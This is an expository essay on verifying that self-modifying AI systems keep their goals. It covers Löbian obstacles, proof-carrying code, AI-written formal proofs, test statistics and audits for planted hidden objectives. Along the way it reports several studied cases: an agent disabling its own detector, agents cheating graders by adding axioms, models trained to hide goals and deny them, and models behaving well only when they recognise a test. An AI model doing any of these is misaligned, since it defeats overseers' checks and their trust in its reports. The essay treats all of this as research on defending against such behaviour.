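Doing M₂'s work in advance is least realistic when M₂ is much more capable than M₁. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares consider this case in *Vingean Reflection* (2015). If M₁ could predict every choice M₂ would make, it would already be as capable as M₂. M₁ therefore has to judge M₂ by general features of its design, such as that it acts only on valid proofs. Löb's theorem blocks this kind of argument.

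M₁ might accept a high probability instead of a proof. Logical induction, developed by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before they are proved or disproved, and revises them as proofs come in. If these probabilities are treated as prices in a betting market, no efficiently computable betting strategy can make unlimited profits from them at limited risk. Löb's theorem restricts what T can prove, but it doesn't forbid M₁ from assigning a 99.9% probability to M₂'s conclusions being right. One respondent in *seeking collaborators* gives up on the Löbian approach because probabilistic results seem strong enough and their solutions look less suspicious.

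Recent work is still far from a practical method. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned technical note, reports a 2025 theorem by Demski, Hsia and Rapoport. Under certain assumptions, an agent that chooses a whole policy in advance, rather than deciding afresh at each step, never strictly prefers an action that modifies itself to the best action that doesn't. One assumption is logical omniscience, which means the agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows. This assumption removes much of the difficulty, since an omniscient M₁ would already know what M₂ was going to prove. The theorem also allows ties, so the agent may still modify itself when it judges that doing so is as good as the best alternative.

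The note tries to replace omniscience with learning by logical induction. It concludes that the apparent advantage of self-modification shrinks to zero on average over time. Even if the proof is right, an average is weak protection against a change that can't be undone. An agent that is badly wrong at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on makes only six mistakes in its first million steps, and its average error tends to zero, but one of those mistakes could be deleting the overflow penalty.

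According to MATS's *Abram Demski* page, Demski's current project uses one logical inductor to represent human scientific and philosophical progress and another to represent progress by AI. The aim is to determine when the first should trust the second.

### What developers can prove from outside

Löb's theorem limits what T can prove about itself, but developers can reason about T in a stronger system. In the storm example, they need only T plus the axiom "T is consistent". If M₂ picked a setting that flooded the tank, T would both prove and disprove the same statement, which the axiom rules out. The developers can therefore prove that M₁ may safely hand over to M₂, whatever the forecast, without repeating any of M₂'s search.

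The same axiom can cover an endless series of updates. Suppose the pump's update rule installs a new controller only after a fixed proof checker confirms a proof in T that the new controller never returns a forbidden setting. Suppose also that no controller can alter the rule or the checker. Each update then needs a proof about the new controller's settings, not about everything its successors will do, so M₁ avoids the obstacle.

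The developers, rather than the system, prove that the goals persist. Every installed controller comes with a proof in T that it conforms to the specification. Conformance is a Π⁰₁ claim, so if T is consistent, the claim is true for every controller. This argument adds only one axiom, the consistency of T, for any number of updates, whereas a chain of ever weaker systems needs a new system for each update. If the specification also requires the controller to give an answer, the developers must assume more than the consistency of T.

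They do need a reason to believe the axiom. For ordinary arithmetic, one is easy to find, because mathematicians have proved its consistency in stronger systems and have used it for a long time without finding a contradiction. Finding one is much harder for a T that also describes water, weather and pumps, where the main risk is a false axiom rather than a contradictory one.

The machine can't simply take over the developers' reasoning either. If M₁ adopted the stronger system, it could approve successors that use T, but not successors that use the stronger system. The developers' argument also depends on the checker and the update rule staying fixed. A Gödel machine may rewrite both, so it has to justify the change itself and faces the same obstacle again.

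Today's self-modifying agents, including the one that Wang, Piękos and colleagues describe in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, mostly rely on benchmark results instead of proofs. Löb's theorem doesn't constrain such systems, but Schmidhuber's guarantee doesn't cover them either.

### Accurate, trusted and as capable as people

People outside a system can sometimes prove things that the system can't. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, turn this into a theorem about AI systems that may answer a question or abstain. They define three properties:

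- A system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer. It may always say "don't know".
- A system is trusted by a group of people if everyone in the group assumes that it is accurate.
- A system has human-level reasoning if it can solve every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution. If the system uses chance, any probability above zero is enough.

They prove that no system has all three. In the simplest case, let V be a system that always finishes and is asked whether programs halt. We can write a program D that runs V on D's own text, then loops forever if V returns "halts" and stops otherwise.

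If V returned "halts" for D, it would be wrong, so an accurate V doesn't return "halts". D therefore halts. Anyone who assumes that V is accurate can prove that D halts, but V can't return that answer, so it lacks human-level reasoning.

The standard proof that halting is undecidable uses a similar program, but its verifier must output "yes" or "no". Here V can also output "don't know", and the theorem gives a case where a correct V must do so. A correct verifier must also output "don't know" for the pump controller whose behavior contradicts its verifier's output. If that controller picks setting 0 whenever the verifier outputs "don't know", anyone who trusts the verifier can prove that the controller conforms, even though the verifier can't output "yes".

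Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to cases where V may run forever or use randomness. They replace D with a program that takes a supposed record of V's computation as input. Checking such a record always takes finite time, even if V runs forever.

They also prove a version with a time limit. For any number of steps N, there is a program with a short proof that it doesn't halt within N steps, given that V is accurate. V itself has to output "don't know" for that program unless it runs for nearly N steps. If N is 10³⁰, that takes about 32 trillion years at a billion steps a second. So the result doesn't depend on infinite computations. It applies, for example, to checking whether one point in a huge but finite network can be reached from another.

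Allowing some error doesn't help much. Suppose V always halts and either abstains or gives a probability within 0.25 of the true one. There is still a program that provably halts with at least 99% probability, but on which V always abstains.

To "trust" V here means to assume that it makes no mistake on any problem, and to use that assumption as a step in a proof. This is much stricter than the everyday sense of confidence based on a good record. Someone who is 99% sure that V is accurate can be at least 99% sure that D halts, but hasn't proved it. Panigrahy and Sharan allow the assumption to rest on a proof, on tests or on both. If the assumption is false, D may loop forever even though someone "proved" that it halts. If a developer has only tested V, the proof about D is therefore no more reliable than those tests.

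Letting V assume that it is accurate, as people may, wouldn't help it with D. If V used that assumption to conclude that D halts, D would loop. D is hard for V because D does the opposite of what V answers, not because V lacks information. A person would have the same problem with a program that waited for her verdict and then did the opposite. Panigrahy and Sharan don't claim that human reasoning is superior in general. A second system that trusts V could also solve D easily, though it would have a troublesome program of its own.

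They acknowledge that V may solve a vast number of interesting problems. They also suggest, somewhat speculatively, that as AI systems become more general, programs that call the system judging them may become plausible. A self-modifying agent that consults a verifier before each update already makes such calls. But it would also have to act against the verdict to cause this kind of trouble, and developers who write the update rule can require the agent to reject any successor that doesn't get a "yes".

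## Proving the claim for one system built to be verified

Engineers who design a system from scratch can design it so that the proof is easy. To prove that such a system conforms to its specification through every change it makes to itself, they take four steps:

1. Write the specification as a judge function J.
2. Choose an invariant, which is a condition that every version must satisfy and that implies conformity to J.
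3. Prove that the first version satisfies the invariant and that every permitted update preserves it.
4. Write the proof in a formal language and run a proof checker on it.

### A pump controller with a gate

Suppose the pump controller has a table T of 256 settings and a gate, a small fixed program that decides whether to install a new table. Anything may propose a table, including a neural network that nobody understands. An update works as follows:

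1. The proposer writes a new table into a separate area of memory.
2. The controller locks that area, so that the proposer can't change entry 230 after the gate has read it.
3. The gate reads the 55 entries for levels 201 to 255.
4. If all 55 are 0 or 1, the gate copies the new table over the old one. Otherwise, it keeps the old one.

The invariant for a version M has two parts:

Inv(M): T[201], …, T[255] are all 0 or 1, and the gate is the original program

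The proof is by induction.

- Launch: the engineer reads the 55 entries and installs the gate, so Inv(M₀) holds.
- Update: suppose Inv(Mₙ) holds, so the original gate handles the next update. If it rejects the new table, the old one stays. If it accepts the new table, all 55 entries are 0 or 1. No step of the update writes to the gate, so Inv(Mₙ₊₁) holds in both cases.
- Conformity: J accepts any setting at level 200 or below. Above 200, the controller returns T[i], which is 0 or 1, and J accepts that too.

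Every version therefore conforms to the specification, whatever data the controller receives. The controller can keep changing indefinitely among the 2⁴⁵⁷ conforming tables, and the proof doesn't depend on how the proposer works.

Copying a table takes time, so the controller briefly has a mixture of old and new entries. The mixture conforms here because J checks each entry separately. If the specification also required that the setting never rise as the level rises, a mixture could violate it. For example, a table with 1 everywhere and a table with 0 everywhere both satisfy this rule, but copying the second over the first from level 0 upward would briefly leave 0 at low levels and 1 at high ones. With such a rule, the controller would have to switch tables in a single step.

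### Finding the right invariant

The condition in the specification doesn't always work as the invariant. Suppose the controller has no gate, and its only update copies one entry of the table to another place. If entry 10 is 3, one update can copy that 3 to entry 230, so "the 55 entries are 0 or 1" can be true before an update and false after it.

The stronger condition "all 256 entries are 0 or 1" does work, because copying never creates a new value. But the launch table must satisfy it too, so the pump can never run above setting 1, even when the tank is almost empty. With the gate, the engineer can allow full speed at low levels.

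Proofs about ordinary programs with loops have the same structure. In *Proof-Carrying Code*, Necula requires each loop to have an invariant, a condition that is true when the loop starts, stays true each time round, and implies the desired result at the end. In one of his examples, a program that adds up the numbers in a list, the invariant is that one register still points to a valid list and another still holds a whole number. He had simple rules for finding invariants when the goal was only to keep data types correct, but he considers the general problem very difficult and the main reason such proofs are hard to produce.

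### What the proof assumes

A proof checker can catch mistakes in reasoning, but it can't catch false assumptions. The proof about the gated controller makes at least four:

- Nothing can rewrite the gate. The agent that disabled its detector in the Darwin Gödel Machine shows the danger. Read-only memory would protect the gate, but it would also make any bug in the gate permanent.
- The hardware does what the proof says it does. If the table stores each setting in two bits, 1 is 01 and 3 is 11, so one flipped bit can turn a permitted setting into full speed.
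- The sensor is truthful. If it is stuck at 150, the controller may run the pump at full speed into a full tank and still conform.
- The specification is right. It still allows the table of zeros, for example.

Engineers can reduce some of these risks with further safeguards, such as a final instruction that lowers any forbidden setting. This would also catch the flipped bit, but they would then have to assume that the instruction works.

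### Proof-carrying code

The gate can judge a table by itself because 55 lookups settle the question. It can't do this for every possible program, but it can require each new program to come with a proof. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, built a system of this kind, which they called proof-carrying code. It lets the kernel of an operating system, the part with full control of the machine, safely run programs from strangers. It works as follows:

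1. The kernel's designers publish a safety policy, which covers such things as the memory a program may read or write, and the axioms that proofs may use.
2. The producer writes a program. A fixed procedure turns its instructions into a logical formula, which is true only if the program obeys the policy.
3. The producer finds a proof of that formula and sends it along with the program.
4. The kernel computes the formula again from the program it received, and checks that the proof is a valid proof of that formula.
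5. If it is, the kernel runs the program without further safety checks.

Because the kernel computes the formula itself, a producer can't attach a proof about a different, safer program. If someone alters the program in transit, the formula will usually change and the proof will no longer match it. The kernel accepts an altered program only if the proof still shows that it is safe.

Necula and Lee tested this on four packet filters, which are small programs that decide which network traffic an application receives. The filters had between 8 and 47 instructions. An automatic prover found each proof in 5 to 10 seconds, though a programmer sometimes had to add facts about arithmetic to it first. The checker was about five pages of C code and checked each proof in 1 to 3 milliseconds. The proofs were about three times as large as the programs.

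The filters ran about ten times faster than the usual kind, for which the kernel checked every memory access as it happened. One filter made up the time spent checking its proof after 1,200 packets, a little over a second of traffic on the network used.

These programs were tiny, and the policy was about memory rather than goals, but the work would be divided the same way for an AI system. The system can supply the great ingenuity that finding a proof may take. Checking the proof takes none, so the developers don't have to trust whoever or whatever found it.

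### Does every supervisor need a supervisor?

Gumbau Mezquita argues that supervision of a general AI system can never end. In the argument, M₁ supervises the system M₀, M₂ supervises M₁, and so on. If a supervisor is weaker than the system below it, it can inspect only part of that system's behaviour, and the system can misbehave in the rest. A supervisor strong enough to avoid this must itself be a general, self-modifying AI, so nobody can be sure that it will keep supervising correctly. Each added supervisor has the same problem. Gumbau Mezquita applies this argument to scalable oversight, a family of proposals for using AI systems to help oversee more capable ones.

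Proof-carrying code shows that a checker can verify a system more general than itself. A checker that always halts can't run arbitrary programs, so it is less general than the controller, which runs its operator's programs and lowers forbidden settings. The checker can still confirm a proof that the controller conforms, because it only has to check the proof's steps. The theorem about the tower also assumes that every supervisor modifies itself, which the checker doesn't do.

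The tower argument, like the preprint's result about repeated testing, leaves out supervisors that read code or proofs. The preprint later states that a verifier of proof-carrying code "remains fast and tractable", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that every adequate supervisor must be as general as the system it supervises.

Another objection in the preprint is that checking each new version comes with no general guarantee of correctness. A fixed, sound checker does provide one, because the gate then installs only versions with a valid proof of conformity. But nobody can guarantee that the next useful update will have such a proof.

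Somebody still has to check the checker. People can do this by reading its five pages of code instead of relying on another program, and Necula and Lee point out that programmers who don't trust their version can write their own. Developers must also trust the hardware and the axioms, but the checker doesn't have to grow as the system becomes more capable.

The worry about regress is more serious when the supervisor relies on judgement instead of checking a proof. If one language model is used to assess whether another's plans look safe, its developers need separate evidence that its assessments are reliable.

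### Safe updates without a proof

The gate for tables accepts every conforming table, so developers who are content with tables lose no flexibility. A gate that requires proofs will reject some conforming programs, because they have no proof in the chosen formal system or only a proof too long for anyone to find.

For example, the gate would reject a controller that would become unsafe only after finding a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture. Most mathematicians believe none exists, but nobody has proved this.

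A rejection doesn't make the pump unsafe, because the old version stays in place. But the system may have to keep a version that wastes power or has a fault the specification doesn't mention. Gumbau Mezquita is right to count this as a drawback of the method.

Developers can often make the proof easier by changing the update. For example, the proof for the Goldbach controller would be easy if its last instruction lowered any forbidden setting. When a program's safety is hard to prove in advance, Necula and Lee suggest adding checks that run with the program, though these slow it down. This works only if a program can recognise a violation in time to prevent it. Nobody knows how to write such a check for "never deceives the user".

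### Verified software written by people

Two well-known projects show that people can verify software of practical size, and how much work it takes. Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported in 2009 that they had proved that the 8,700 lines of C in an operating-system kernel called seL4 conform to a formal specification of what the kernel should do. The proof ran to about 200,000 lines in the proof assistant Isabelle. It took about 20 person-years, including work on reusable tools, while designing and writing the kernel took about two. The original proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware and about 600 lines of assembly code were correct.

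CompCert is a C compiler with a proof in Coq that the compiled program behaves as the source program requires. Xavier Leroy reported in 2009 that it consisted of about 42,000 lines of Coq, roughly three quarters of them proof, and had taken about three person-years. In 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested C compilers on random programs. They found errors in the unverified parts of CompCert, but none in the verified part after about six years of computing time. They found errors in the corresponding part of the other compilers.

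Both teams could say precisely what they wanted. A compiler has an unusually clear specification, because the meaning of the source program already determines what the compiled program should do. Developers of an AI system would have to do the same work without a specification that clear.

### Proofs written by AI

Language models are taking over much of the work of writing proofs. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave models formal specifications and asked for both a program and a proof that it conforms. The models usually had five attempts and received the checker's error messages after each failure. They succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language whose verifier finds many proof steps automatically. The rate was 44% in Verus, a similar tool for the language Rust, and 27% in the proof assistant Lean, where the model must write more of the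 proof itself. On an older kind of Dafny task, where the model is given the program and writes only the proof, the best success rate rose from 68% to 96% in about a year.

Most of those tasks involved a single function, but newer results cover larger projects. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan and Kan (2026) let an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 choose its own approach to proving lemmas in existing Coq projects. It proved every lemma they gave it without help from a Coq expert, including all 318 in the reglang project. Earlier AI provers had proved barely one in eight of the reglang lemmas.

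Building a whole verified project is harder. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) gave agents 43 Lean projects with 2,705 specifications in total. The agents had 90 minutes to write the code and prove that it met every specification. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, completed 27 projects, and Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8. GPT-5.5 proved 87.3% of the specifications, but the rest tended to cluster in the same projects. Ye and colleagues attribute these failures to missing invariants that several proofs needed at once. Step 2 of the pump procedure is thus also where the strongest agent failed most often. The time limit also held back Claude Opus 4.8, which was still writing proofs when the 90 minutes ended.

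Ye and colleagues found five cases in which an agent made its task easier by replacing a complicated algorithm with a simpler one that met the same specifications. In these cases, the agents proved all 250 specifications using the simpler algorithms, but only 201 when they had to keep the original ones. The simpler programs were correct but slower. A self-modifying system could likewise choose a slower version of itself when it can't prove that a faster one is safe.

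The agents also tried to cheat, and the graders rejected GPT-5.5's work for this reason on 14% of the specifications it failed to prove. An agent that can add its own axioms can prove anything, so the graders allow only axioms from a fixed list and copy the agent's work into a fresh version of the project before checking it. A gate that accepts proofs from an AI system needs similar protection.

### Who writes the specification?

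AI has helped much less with writing specifications than with finding proofs. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) added formal specifications to 500 real requests, written in ordinary language, to fix or change Python software, then tested Claude Opus 4.8 on them. About a quarter of the fixes that passed every test were still wrong for some input. The model resolved 85.0% of the requests without a formal specification and 95.1% with a correct one. When it had to write its own specification, it did no better than with none.

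Only 56% of the specifications it wrote passed an audit. Ma and colleagues also report that 51% of the specifications for resolved requests and 92% of those for unresolved ones failed the audit. Those failure rates would mean that fewer than half passed, so the two results must be based on different counts. The most common fault was that a specification covered only part of the required behaviour.

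In one request, for example, a plotting program was cutting off part of a histogram because it calculated the edges of the plot from too few points. A specification that seems natural, that every point must lie inside the edges, would also allow a program to draw an enormous, almost empty plot. The benchmark's specification therefore also requires each edge to touch at least one point.

Even then, the proof covers a version of the fix written in a language built for verification, while the software itself is in Python. Ma and colleagues compare the two on at least 100,000 inputs and have language models look for differences, but they can't prove the two versions equivalent. They also accept that no formal guarantee can show that a specification matches what somebody meant in ordinary language.

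Ye and colleagues offer a partial remedy by letting agents submit proofs that no program could meet a specification, or that several specifications contradict one another. These proofs exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed. This method can show that a judge function is unsatisfiable, but it can't reveal that a satisfiable one specifies the wrong thing.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend these methods from software to AI systems that act in the physical world. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that this is the only path to controllable general AI. They expect AI to find the proofs, which people can check without trusting the AI. Because neural networks are hard to verify directly, they also propose having AI extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code that comes with a proof.

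David Dalrymple and colleagues set out a more general framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three parts:

- A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification says which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The guarantee can be a limit on the probability of harm. Suppose that, in the world model for the pump, the sensor is wrong on any given day with a probability of at most 1 in 10,000, and the tank can't overflow while the sensor is right and the controller conforms. A proof that the controller conforms then limits the probability of an overflow to 1 in 10,000 per day. Adding up the daily limits gives at most 3.65% for a year, even if failures on different days are related. But the 1 in 10,000 has to come from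 experience with such sensors, and if the true figure is 1 in 100, the guarantee is false even though the proof is valid.

In 2024, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme based on this approach, with Dalrymple as its director. The programme aimed to develop a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would keep other AI systems within limits people could verify, for uses such as balancing an electricity grid.

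Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about symbols, so they apply to the world only as far as the model matches it. For the threats people worry about most, such as engineered diseases, Dickson says nobody has a model of the human body or of society that is anywhere near good enough. Even with a perfect model, a proof about what will happen would need measurements of the starting conditions that nobody can make. Dickson also doubts that AI will remove these obstacles in time to help.

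Progress in AI-written proofs only partly weakens the last objection. Proofs now take much less work to produce, but better provers don't supply missing knowledge about biology or make measurements of the world more precise.

The usual reply to the other objections is that a world model can be cautious instead of exact. For example, engineers can prove that a tank won't overflow without predicting the rain, if they assume that water never flows in faster than 5 litres per second. The proof then covers every pattern of rain that keeps the flow within that limit. Engineers can also measure the flow and switch to an emergency drain if it exceeds the limit.

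This reply works for tanks, and probably for much of an electricity grid, where engineers know the physical limits, but it works badly for systems whose effects depend on what people do. A model of a chatbot's effects that was cautious enough to be true would have to allow for almost any message leading somebody to do almost anything, so no verifier could approve the chatbot.

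## Weighing evidence where there is no proof

Nobody can yet prove that a large language model has the goals in its specification, so developers rely on tests, audits and attempts to interpret the network's internal workings. This evidence can strongly support one claim while providing almost no support for another.

### What a clean test record establishes

Suppose a model fails on a proportion p of the inputs it meets in use. If testers draw n inputs independently from the same source, the chance that they see no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% confidence limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

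(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the testers can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.03%, or 300 failures in a million uses. To lower this limit to one failure in a million uses, they would need about 3 million tests without a failure.

"95% confidence" means that a model with a failure rate of 0.03% or more would pass all 10,000 tests at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that the model tested has a 95% chance of being below that limit. The difference matters when a system tries out many versions of itself. If it produces 100 candidates that each fail on 0.03% of inputs, about five will pass all the tests by luck, and an update rule that requires a clean record will pick one of those five.

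The calculation also depends on several assumptions:

- The test inputs resemble the inputs in use. Ten thousand pump readings from a dry summer tell an engineer little about a storm.
- The tests are independent. Ten thousand rewordings of one request may be worth little more than a single test.
- The grader recognises failures. If it misses half of them, the limit doubles to 0.06%.
- The model behaves the same way whether or not it recognises that it is in a test.
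- The system doesn't change. After each modification, the count starts again at zero, unless someone can prove that the change leaves the tested behaviour alone.

The first assumption failed at OpenAI in 2026. The company's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways earlier tests hadn't captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and added monitoring before restoring limited access. It now recommends tests whose tasks match real use in length as well as content.

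A failure rate also leaves out how bad each failure is and whether anyone is trying to cause it. An attacker chooses inputs that are likely to cause failures, and so may find in an afternoon a failure that random testing would find once in a million tries.

### Agarwal's two theorems

Agarwal tries to establish what any verifier can guarantee, whether it uses tests or not. The verifier takes a model and returns "aligned" or "unaligned", and Agarwal would like it to have three properties:

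- Soundness: it never approves a misaligned model.
- Full coverage: it approves every aligned model. (Agarwal calls this completeness, but it has nothing to do with the completeness of a specification.)
- Tractability: its running time is at most polynomial in the size of the model.

The first theorem is that a sound verifier with full coverage can't be tractable. For ReLU networks, this follows from the NP-completeness of verifying them, assuming P ≠ NP. For models that can run any program, it follows from Rice's theorem.

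The second theorem states that a sound and tractable verifier can't have full coverage. It assumes that alignment concerns so many inputs that, on any finite set of them, some aligned model and some misaligned model give the same outputs. A tractable verifier has time to try only a limited number of inputs. Agarwal argues that the verifier must give two such models the same verdict, so it either approves the misaligned one or rejects the aligned one.

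A verifier can still have any two of soundness, full coverage and speed. Exact solvers for small networks are sound and have full coverage, but can take exponential time. Methods that calculate bounds on the outputs are fast and sound, but are often inconclusive beyond a limited region of inputs. Tests and benchmark scores are fast and apply to any model, but they aren't sound because a bad model can pass, as in the calculation with 10,000 tests.

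The first theorem holds as a worst-case result. The second covers only verifiers with access to nothing but the model's outputs, although Agarwal's definition gives the verifier the model itself. Agarwal claims that the second barrier would remain even if P = NP, but a fast verifier that read the parameters could then answer the NP-complete questions about ReLU networks exactly.

Agarwal also calculates how often such a verifier must wrongly reject aligned classifiers when each classifier returns 1 for inputs above a stored threshold θ. With n test inputs, some gap between them is at least 1/(n + 1) wide. If the highest permitted threshold lies in the middle of that gap, the verifier has to reject aligned classifiers across a range of at least 1/(2(n + 1)), or 5% for nine inputs. But this result depends on setting the limit after the verifier has chosen its inputs. Developers know their own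 specification, so they can choose inputs to match it. If θ may be at most 0.05, they can test the single input 0.05. An output of 1 shows that θ is below 0.05, and the only aligned classifier they reject is the one with θ at exactly 0.05.

An experiment in the same paper has a similar weakness. Agarwal trained a network with two inputs and 32 ReLU units to return at least 0.5 throughout a square region, then applied a fast, sound method of calculating bounds. The method confirmed the requirement on boxes that covered up to 49% of the region, and was inconclusive on larger ones. Agarwal takes this as confirmation of the second theorem, but it shows only the limits of one fast method. A program could find the network's exact minimum almost instantly, because 32 lines divide a plane into at most 529 pieces and the network's output is linear on each piece, so the program would only need to check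 the corners of the pieces.

Agarwal's practical advice holds despite these objections. Anyone who makes a safety claim should state which of the three properties they give up, which inputs and which specification the claim covers, and what it does not cover.

### Does good behaviour fit every goal?

The philosopher Marcus Arvan draws a more sweeping conclusion in *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (Scientific American, 2025). He compares two goals that a language model might have learned. One is to tell people the truth, and the other is to tell the truth until it gains power over humanity at the start of 2026 and then lie. Everything the model says before that date fits both goals. Later evidence can rule out the second goal, but not similar goals in which the model starts lying at a still later date or under some other condition. Arvan concludes that no research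 can reveal whether a model will misbehave until it is too late, and he says that his paper in the journal *AI & Society* proves this.

One reply is that this reasoning would defeat all learning from experience. Every loaf anyone has eaten fits both "bread is nourishing" and "bread is nourishing until next Tuesday and poisonous afterwards", yet people have good reason to eat bread next Wednesday. David Hume raised the general problem in the eighteenth century, and in the twentieth Nelson Goodman gave it a form close to Arvan's, with a colour word that means green before a certain date and blue after it. Arvan's own remedy also relies on experience. He proposes controlling AI as societies control people, through police, armies and social incentives, and he can recommend this only because such incentives have worked before.

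The number of rival goals doesn't make misalignment likely either. Someone can be 99% confident that a model is truthful and divide the remaining 1% among infinitely many rival goals, giving half of it to the first, a quarter to the second and so on. Arvan writes that if models were misaligned, people would probably find out only after the harm. An endless list of possible goals can't support that claim about probability.

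But this reply doesn't make the test record much more useful as evidence. Suppose the odds are 99 to 1 that a model is truthful rather than truthful only until it gains power. A model with either goal would pass every test, so after 10,000 clean tests the odds are still 99 to 1. The same tests all but rule out a model that lies at random 1% of the time, since its chance of passing them all is about 2 in 10⁴⁴.

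AI also differs from bread in that it can react to tests. A model with a hidden goal would have a reason to behave well in any test it recognised, so developers should expect good behaviour whether or not the model has such a goal. To revise their estimate of how likely a hidden goal is, they need evidence about how training produces goals or about what is inside the model.

Arvan also rejects evidence from inside the network, because researchers can examine it in only a tiny fraction of the situations it might encounter. That is a fair objection to watching a network's activity, but not to proof. A pump controller with a fixed table and no clock, counter or other memory can't change its behaviour on a certain date, and an engineer can prove this by reading the code. Nobody can read a language model's weights in this way, and a model's behaviour can depend on a date given in its prompt. Arvan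 identifies a real gap in the evidence about today's models, but doesn't show that nobody could ever close it.

### Audits for hidden objectives

Researchers can test how good an audit is by giving a model a hidden objective for the auditors to find. Samuel Marks and colleagues did this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), one team trained a language model to exploit known biases in its reward model, the program that scores answers during training, and not to reveal that it was doing so. Other teams, who didn't know the objective, then investigated the model with behavioural tests, tools for studying the network's internals, and analysis of the training data.

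Three of the four teams found the objective. They relied heavily on the training data, which the fourth team could not access. Four teams and one model are a small sample, but the result suggests that an outside auditor who can only talk to a model is at a serious disadvantage.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports a later, much larger experiment. The researchers planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model. Examples include flattering users, quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and faking solutions to impossible programming problems. For each behaviour, they trained some copies on conversations that demonstrated it and others on invented documents that described it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which made 56 models in all.

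The investigator was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if any of them was right. The agent audited each model 16 times with each tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A second model starts many texts for the target to continue, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
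| A second model sets up many conversations in which the target writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| A second model writes many openings for the target's own answers | 51.6% |
| Records of conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Changes to the network's activity meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The success rate depended heavily on how the team had trained the target model. Averaged over all tools, it was 51.3% for the easiest group, models that had learned from documents and received the milder training against confessing. It was 22.2% for models that had learned from conversations and received the stronger training, and on these no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

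Developers can use these rates to estimate how likely a hidden objective is after an audit finds nothing. Suppose the audit never raises a false alarm, and developers initially think there is a 10% chance that the model has a hidden objective. If the audit would find such an objective 58% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 4.5%. With a success rate of 22.2%, finding nothing lowers it only to about 8%.

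Even these figures may be too optimistic. Ten guesses are generous, and every model in the main comparison had a planted behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show how often the agent would report one in a model that had none. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that behaviours planted by narrow training may be easier to find than ones that emerge during ordinary training. But Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a stronger investigator might do better. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that auditors who could only query a model generally missed a secret loyalty unless they already knew whom it served.

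### What a model's internals add

Looking inside a system can reveal a difference in goals that its behaviour hides, as with the pump controllers that penalise overflow and motor wear. Investigators need tools to interpret the activity inside a neural network.

AuditBench included one success for a tool called a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activity into features that people can often interpret. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to specific laws. Using ordinary chat, the agent found this in 1 of 16 audits. With the autoencoder, the agent saw features related to AI governance and criticism of government, which led it to ask about AI policy, and it found the scepticism in 8 of 16 audits. With two of the tools that prompted the model in many different ways, it succeeded in 15 of 16 audits each.

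Overall, the five tools that used internals raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% in the easiest group, but lowered it by three to four points with the stronger training against confessing. None of them helped with a model that gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. The agent discovered that behaviour with a tool that made the model write its users' messages, because the model invented users who worked at Anthropic.

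*AI Integrity* (2026) is more positive about examining internals, arguing that it can often detect backdoors (behaviours that only a particular trigger sets off) that behavioural tests miss. The two findings are compatible because AuditBench measured what one agent managed to do with its tools, and the agent sometimes had the right information but didn't understand it. When the autoencoder showed features for competitive programming problems, for example, the agent asked general questions about coding and never discovered that the model was faking its solutions.

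Another difficulty is that a feature may accompany a behaviour without causing it. Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Aligning AI Through Internal Understanding*, argue that some methods can reveal causes. In one, activation patching, researchers copy part of a network's activity from one run into another and see whether the output changes. If it does, that part affects the output, at least for those inputs.

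Interventions can also create false evidence. In AuditBench, changes meant to make models more honest often made them confess to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating these. A confession from a model changed in this way is therefore weak evidence that it has a bad goal.

Developers also monitor the internal activity of models as they run. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI has classifiers that inspect this activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity that triggered it. This can limit the damage from a wrong goal even if nobody found it in advance.

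### How developers argue that a model is safe

When AI companies release a major model, they usually publish a system card, which reports the model's safety tests. Its claims are typically comparisons. In 2023, for example, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to produce disallowed content. As Agarwal points out, OpenAI measured this on its own test prompts, so the result sets no limit on what the model does with other prompts. Readers also depend on the company's choice of what to test and report. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* (2026) quotes David Robinson, the lead writer of the card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, who resigned because he thinks AI companies aren't nearly careful enough. His resignation is a reason to want outside checks, though it doesn't show that any result in the card is wrong.

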